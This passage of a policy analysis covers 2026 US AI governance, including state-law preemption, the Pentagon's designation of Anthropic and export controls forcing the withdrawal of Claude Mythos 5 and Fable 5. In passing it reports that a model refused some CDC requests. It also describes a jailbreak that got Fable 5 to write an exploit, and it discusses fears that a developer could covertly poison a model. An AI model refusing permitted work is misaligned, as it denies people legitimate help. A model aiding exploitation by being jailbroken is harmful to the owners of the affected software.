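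In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in the House. It would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Within four months, the federal duties legislators offered in return for pre-emption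 had become much stricter than anything in SB 53.

By then members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The November midterm elections changed the bargaining. Democrats won majorities of 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with some seats still undecided, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Trump can veto a bill that leaves state laws in place, and Democrats can refuse to pass one that removes them without a strong replacement. Both sides therefore have reason to compromise, but either may prefer the status quo to a bad deal.

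In court, the administration has also opposed laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban. A victory for xAI would settle little about SB 53, which regulates developers' safety practices rather than a particular use of AI. In July the administration had proposed measures against state laws that it accused of imposing ideology on AI. Its main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

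Despite the December order, other states were also increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### One national rule or state action

The best argument for a single national rule is that a company trains a frontier model once and offers it across the country. It cannot easily build a separate version for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there. Each state could also define an incident differently, leaving a company to compare reporting deadlines during an emergency when it should be containing the damage.

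Catastrophic risks are also largely a matter of national security. The federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and it has a specialist body to test models, CAISI, which according to WilmerHale is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An emergency-services office in California and a financial regulator in New York have neither. If several states each receive confidential reports on unreleased models, spies have several places to look for them, and no single agency may see the whole pattern. California accepted part of this argument within its own borders when it passed SB 53, which prohibits cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

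Trump's order focuses more on the burden on start-ups, which can least afford to follow many different laws. That may be a good objection to broad laws such as Colorado's, but it is weak against the two frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A patchwork of differing frontier laws is also mostly a prediction, since New York replaced much of its own bill with California's text. It could still come true if New York's office adds requirements or other states write different laws.

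Supporters of state action can reply that the alternative so far has been no binding federal safety law. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement by executive order, but neither a president nor a governor can revoke a state statute that way. State attorneys general can also enforce state law against a developer that has good relations with the White House. And states can test rules before Congress sets one for the whole country. SB 53's first year showed that its definition of an incident was too narrow, a problem legislators would have been unlikely to discover if a moratorium had blocked the law.

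Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict. New York's law has a similar provision, but developers must send the state copies of their federal reports.

The two cases are therefore partly compatible. The need for uniformity is a reason for Congress to pass a law, but a poor reason to remove state duties before a federal law replaces them. The sides disagree about whether a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum. A minimum would let states respond to new dangers but bring back some inconsistency between their laws. A maximum would give developers one set of rules, but if Congress made those rules too weak, no state could correct the mistake until Congress acted again or the pre-emption expired.

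## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, from February 2026

Anthropic's terms prohibited the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department pressed Anthropic to drop both limits. When the company refused in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California has since ruled against the government, and an appeals court in Washington has ruled for it on a separate designation.

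### From contract to ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its terms for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, including the two bans.

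In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms by email for three months.

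Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

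Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury was ending its use of Claude, State Department staff had instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders.

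OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI services on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Security Management's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman invited questions about the work on social media on 1 March. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI took note of how the government had treated its competitor. That is plausible, but the two companies probably started from different positions, and OpenAI signed so quickly that it was probably negotiating the contract before the ban.

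### What a designation does

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. It was the first applied to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Congress wrote the older statute, section 3252 of Title 10, because it feared that a global technology industry would let enemies slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must:

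- consult procurement officials;
- find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available;
- tell congressional committees which alternatives the department considered and why they would not work.

The department's own regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

The newer statute is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader because the risk can come from "any person" and includes manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. An agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but can act first if national security makes the matter urgent. A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the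 Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Suspended, 26 March 2026 | Left in force, 8 April 2026 |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

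A supply chain risk designation also affects other contractors. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into suppliers' contracts. But the Justice Department said in the California case that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. They could also use it to write software for a national security system under a general licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

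Hegseth's original announcement had been much wider, banning all business with Anthropic, which the government later conceded he had no legal authority to do. By then, the announcement had led more than 100 businesses to contact Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

### The California case

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. Within three weeks, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. In August she ruled all three unlawful.

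Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the department vetted and praised the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

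She also held that the statute did not apply to Anthropic. She reasoned that Section 3252 targets covert sabotage and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither his notices to Congress nor the rest of the record discussed any. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the risk assessment instead of the intelligence under secretary.

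The government's technical case changed during the litigation. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that an installed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this evidence, but argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin held that the company had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to correct such errors before the government acted.

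Lin thought the government's other conduct also made its stated fear look like a pretext. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for national purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not order the department to buy Claude, and Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

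### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to military judgement. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing the department's AI purchases during an armed conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a resounding victory for the military, according to Fox News.

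On 25 September the same panel ruled two to one for the government. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised.

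Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

The two courts' rulings conflict partly because they judged different measures. Lin reviewed a ban across the whole government and an attempted boycott by private companies, both announced in angry social media posts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the department's supply chain, under a statute that does not require an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin saw no articulable reason to think Anthropic would tamper with a model, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the fear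 was reasonable.

Concern about how a developer's values affect its product has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem that Anthropic then worked to fix. Nobody showed that the refusals were deliberate. Sabotage would be harder to detect than a refusal, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But this is true of every developer's models, including those of companies that accept the department's terms, so the fear of sabotage is a better reason to test all suppliers more than to exclude one.

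On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed elsewhere. CCIA, an industry association whose members include government contractors, warns of new uncertainty for suppliers in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

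The full court had not announced a decision by mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, and in September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lin's ruling lifts the wider ban, so other agencies can buy from the company.

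### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that a supplier should not set military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can outlaw a use of AI, but neither can replace a company's chief executive. A commander also needs to know in advance that a tool will be available. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. Even Lawfare, which considered the designation legally flawed from the start, accepted that Claude, as a supplier's product, raised some concerns about reliability.

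Anthropic agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argues that a supplier may decline to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. It said it banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because the model was not reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. It said it banned surveillance partly because AI could affect Americans' privacy in ways that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

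The reliability argument weakens as models improve, and the department could test it. The surveillance argument depends on whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit when the technology has changed faster than the law, not on Claude's quality. The government can answer that updating the law is Congress's job, but until Congress does, the contract may be the only limit.

Neither argument settles whether the government may punish a supplier that says no. Both sides accept that the department could have bought from someone else, which would have respected both its authority over operations and Anthropic's freedom to refuse. The department would have lost a model that Hegseth admired, but he later gave up that model anyway.

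### The government as a customer

The contract alone gave the department little leverage, because even at its maximum value it would have brought Anthropic $100 million a year, about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because other agencies and defence contractors would leave too. A small developer that depended on public contracts might have had to give in, but Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the department as a customer.

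Pressure on one company can also influence others. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. These are predictions from parties with an interest in the outcome, and other developers may have accepted the department's terms for commercial reasons.

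Claude's capability mattered mainly because it made the department want the model. The government was not responding to Anthropic's size or to an incident caused by its models. In most safety regulation, officials ask a developer to add safeguards, and in June 2026 the same administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. As a customer, however, it had pressed the company to loosen a limit. Another administration could use the same purchasing power to demand stricter tests or safeguards. It would not need a new statute, and the public might never see the terms, since many details of this negotiation became public only because Anthropic sued.

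## US government control over model releases, April to December 2026

In April 2026, while still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By August the Trump administration had designed a programme for testing such models before release, used export controls to force two of them off the market for two to three weeks, and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of another. The administration maintains that developers decide what to release and when. Its critics say the United States now licenses frontier models without any law that sets out how.

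### Mythos and the official reaction

An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program can break into many of the systems that run it until someone writes a fix and users install it. Claude Mythos Preview could find very complex flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly reduces the time hackers need to prepare an attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of flaws. The skill is just as useful to defenders, who can search their own software for flaws first. Officials therefore had reason to keep such models away from hackers but also to get them quickly to banks, hospitals and utilities.

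On 5 May the administration announced that several leading developers had signed voluntary agreements to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to their models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. Officials were also drafting an executive order. Some of them compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs, but the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The original draft asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release. The administration shelved the order for a time after White House officials and companies objected that it could harm innovation. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive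 and compulsory the programme should be.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a softer version on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but sets no size threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A start-up's model could therefore qualify even if a much larger model that was poor at hacking did not. The order is narrower than Biden's 2023 order, which also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control.

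Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the other trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have early access, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

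The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If several companies use powerful models to scan the same program, its maintainers may receive many overlapping reports and not know which flaw to repair first. The voluntary clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that the flaws are real and sets priorities for repairs. It opened in July as Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

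Much of the later argument concerns a clause under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This is weaker than a ban, because it only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for compulsory licensing. Another clause expressly preserves whatever powers they have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

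### The order to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for potentially harmful hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Government staff had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

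At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for documents about the government's policy.

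The ban applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet or billing address may show where a customer is, but it can't reliably distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American colleague, and any mistake could have been a crime. Anthropic kept its older models running.

Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter. Anthropic learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem because it is a major shareholder in Anthropic, though it also develops competing models.

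Anthropic considered the finding minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the withdrawal denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have worried more about what the next jailbreak would unlock than about this one. But Commerce did not say so in the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

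### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, can use these letters to tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

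Both powers apply only to exports, and it is doubtful that answering a customer's question is one. A Fable user sends a prompt over the internet and gets back an answer, but the model weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

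To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed the concept of a "deemed export". Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chat with a model releases the technology behind it. The government could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The article counters that a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from the rule on deemed exports. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled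 release.

The licence requirement was also too broad for the military-intelligence rule, which concerns a short list of countries. It applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The interim power for emerging technologies fits better because it isn't tied to that list of countries, but it still requires an export.

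Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Five days earlier, members of Congress had written to Commerce, describing the action as a significant new application of export-control powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Commerce dropped the controls a week after the suit. That removed most of the harm Legion complained of, so the court may not rule on the government's legal theory. Without a ruling, another administration could use the theory again.

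### The terms of restoration

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. This order of return makes sense if the aim was to give defenders access before attackers, but hundreds of millions of ordinary users waited longest for the version Anthropic had built for them.

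On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to BIS's evaluation of the risk "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Its main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that good, the case for withdrawing the model is harder to understand.

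Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to find and address security risks proactively, among other conditions, according to the German broadcaster DW, citing Reuters. Anthropic has published four commitments of its own:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign staff to help with the testing.
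- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse.
- It will give the government computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary testing standard for all frontier AI developers.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale would be useful in disputes like the one over the June order, in which the two sides could not agree on whether the problem was serious. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored near the bottom for how much it added to existing tools.

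After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would regain access.

### GPT-5.6

Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the withdrawal left open whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or starting a policy for the whole industry. OpenAI's next release suggested an industry-wide policy. Two parts of the White House, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners that the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like"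 capability.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, the most powerful of which is Sol. It gave the government the names of customers and received feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted the delay because it saw this as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

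Sol did not fall into the most dangerous category under OpenAI's own rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request, though it conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. The government was therefore more cautious than OpenAI's safety framework required. That is desirable in an outside check if the extra caution had a sound basis, but the public cannot tell whether it did.

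CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to the Axios source, Altman also talked to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release, and that any tests or meetings are voluntary.

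OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company said the government's leadership had given it a green light, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### The framework that nobody published

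The administration met the 60-day deadline for the framework, which fell on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

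The government showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies that month and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the government to publish it, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A start-up that does not know which abilities will trigger a review cannot plan a launch or tell investors how long it might take.

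The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. Pre-release review might matter most for these models, because a developer cannot withdraw one after thousands of people have copied it. However, many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American programme would have little influence over their developers.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It pointed out that the June order classifies only the benchmark, so the procedure for early access and the choice of trusted partners could in principle be public. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but these revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), by Adam Conner of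 the Center for American Progress, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

In early November the National Cyber Director's office refused to produce the key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No report of their publication had appeared by early December.

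Most of what is known about who decides comes from the June order and the two summer cases. The NSA director determines whether a model is covered. CAISI tests models and safeguards, but the order does not name it or give it any power to decide. It takes part through the Commerce Department, which had to be consulted on the framework. Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. For Mythos 5, the partners were on a list attached to Lutnick's letter, while for GPT-5.6 the two sides exchanged names and comments. Neither the criteria nor the full list of partners is public.

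### How closely this resembles licensing

A company that needs a licence normally applies to an authority, which judges the application against a known standard and issues a decision that the company can appeal. The events of 2026 match some parts of that process better than others.

| | Export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Executive Order 14409 and the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no stated test for a model to pass | None published | Classified benchmark for coverage; no known test for whether a covered model is safe to release |
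| Application | Formal licence application for each export | Preview for officials, with customers' names | Voluntary request and access |
| Decision | Signed letters from the Commerce Secretary | "Green light" according to OpenAI, denied by the White House | NSA director decides on coverage; the order provides for no decision on release |
| Appeal | No published process; a customer sued | None | The order creates no enforceable rights |

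From 12 June, giving either of Anthropic's two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to a foreigner legally required a licence, so the government's control over them was no longer only de facto. In practice, the requirement kept both models from everyone until 26 June, when Lutnick exempted the listed users of Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the controls ended. The White House's position is accurate for OpenAI in the narrow sense that no known law or order required it to wait. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Lutnick as saying after the June dispute that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which implies that the model needed approval.

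Licensing exists *de facto* if companies behave as if they need permission, as OpenAI did. It had planned an open launch and disliked the alternative, but accepted it two weeks after watching its competitor Anthropic lose its best models overnight. The Center for American Progress infers that the export order against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to every developer. But OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before that order, and it may have agreed to a two-week delay out of caution or to protect its reputation. Whether the programme is voluntary will become clear only if a developer refuses a request and releases a model anyway, and none is known to have done so. Two cases from a single summer are also weak evidence of how routine releases are treated, especially when the rules written afterwards remain secret.

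Developers have less protection than a licence would give them, since a company can generally rely on a licence as long as it keeps to the conditions. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before release and still had to withdraw it three days after the launch. OpenAI has no document that would protect GPT-5.6 from a similar forced withdrawal. Because officials deny making any decision about that model, a company that disagreed with them would have trouble finding a decision to challenge in court.

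Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". That description seems fair for the most powerful models in June and July 2026, but for the months since then it is plausible and unproven. Mayer Brown describes a more orderly way to use the same export powers. Once BIS has identified the technical abilities that worry it, it could publish a control on any model that has them, so that developers would at least know the standard.

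### Security, secrecy and favouritism

The national-security defence of the restrictions is that if a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, giving only defenders access for even a few weeks could prevent serious damage. The government cannot restore that exclusive access after a general release. Congress had passed no law for this situation, so officials used the powers they had. Their choice of targets also fits this defence. GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability, and the government restricted both companies' models within a month, although the companies had very different relations with the administration. Company size had no formal role. Even the Center for American Progress, one of the strongest critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

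There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Hostile states could learn from published test questions which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, because a government can publish review deadlines, the qualifications for trusted partners and a way to contest decisions without revealing information that would help an attacker.

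Criticism from the right focuses on arbitrary state power. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on the state. This is a sharp reversal for an administration that had repealed Biden's much weaker reporting requirement as too burdensome.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress objects and worries more about whom officials would favour. It imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. These abuses are hypothetical, but the concern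 has some force because the criteria and the partners are both secret, so nobody outside the process could detect one.

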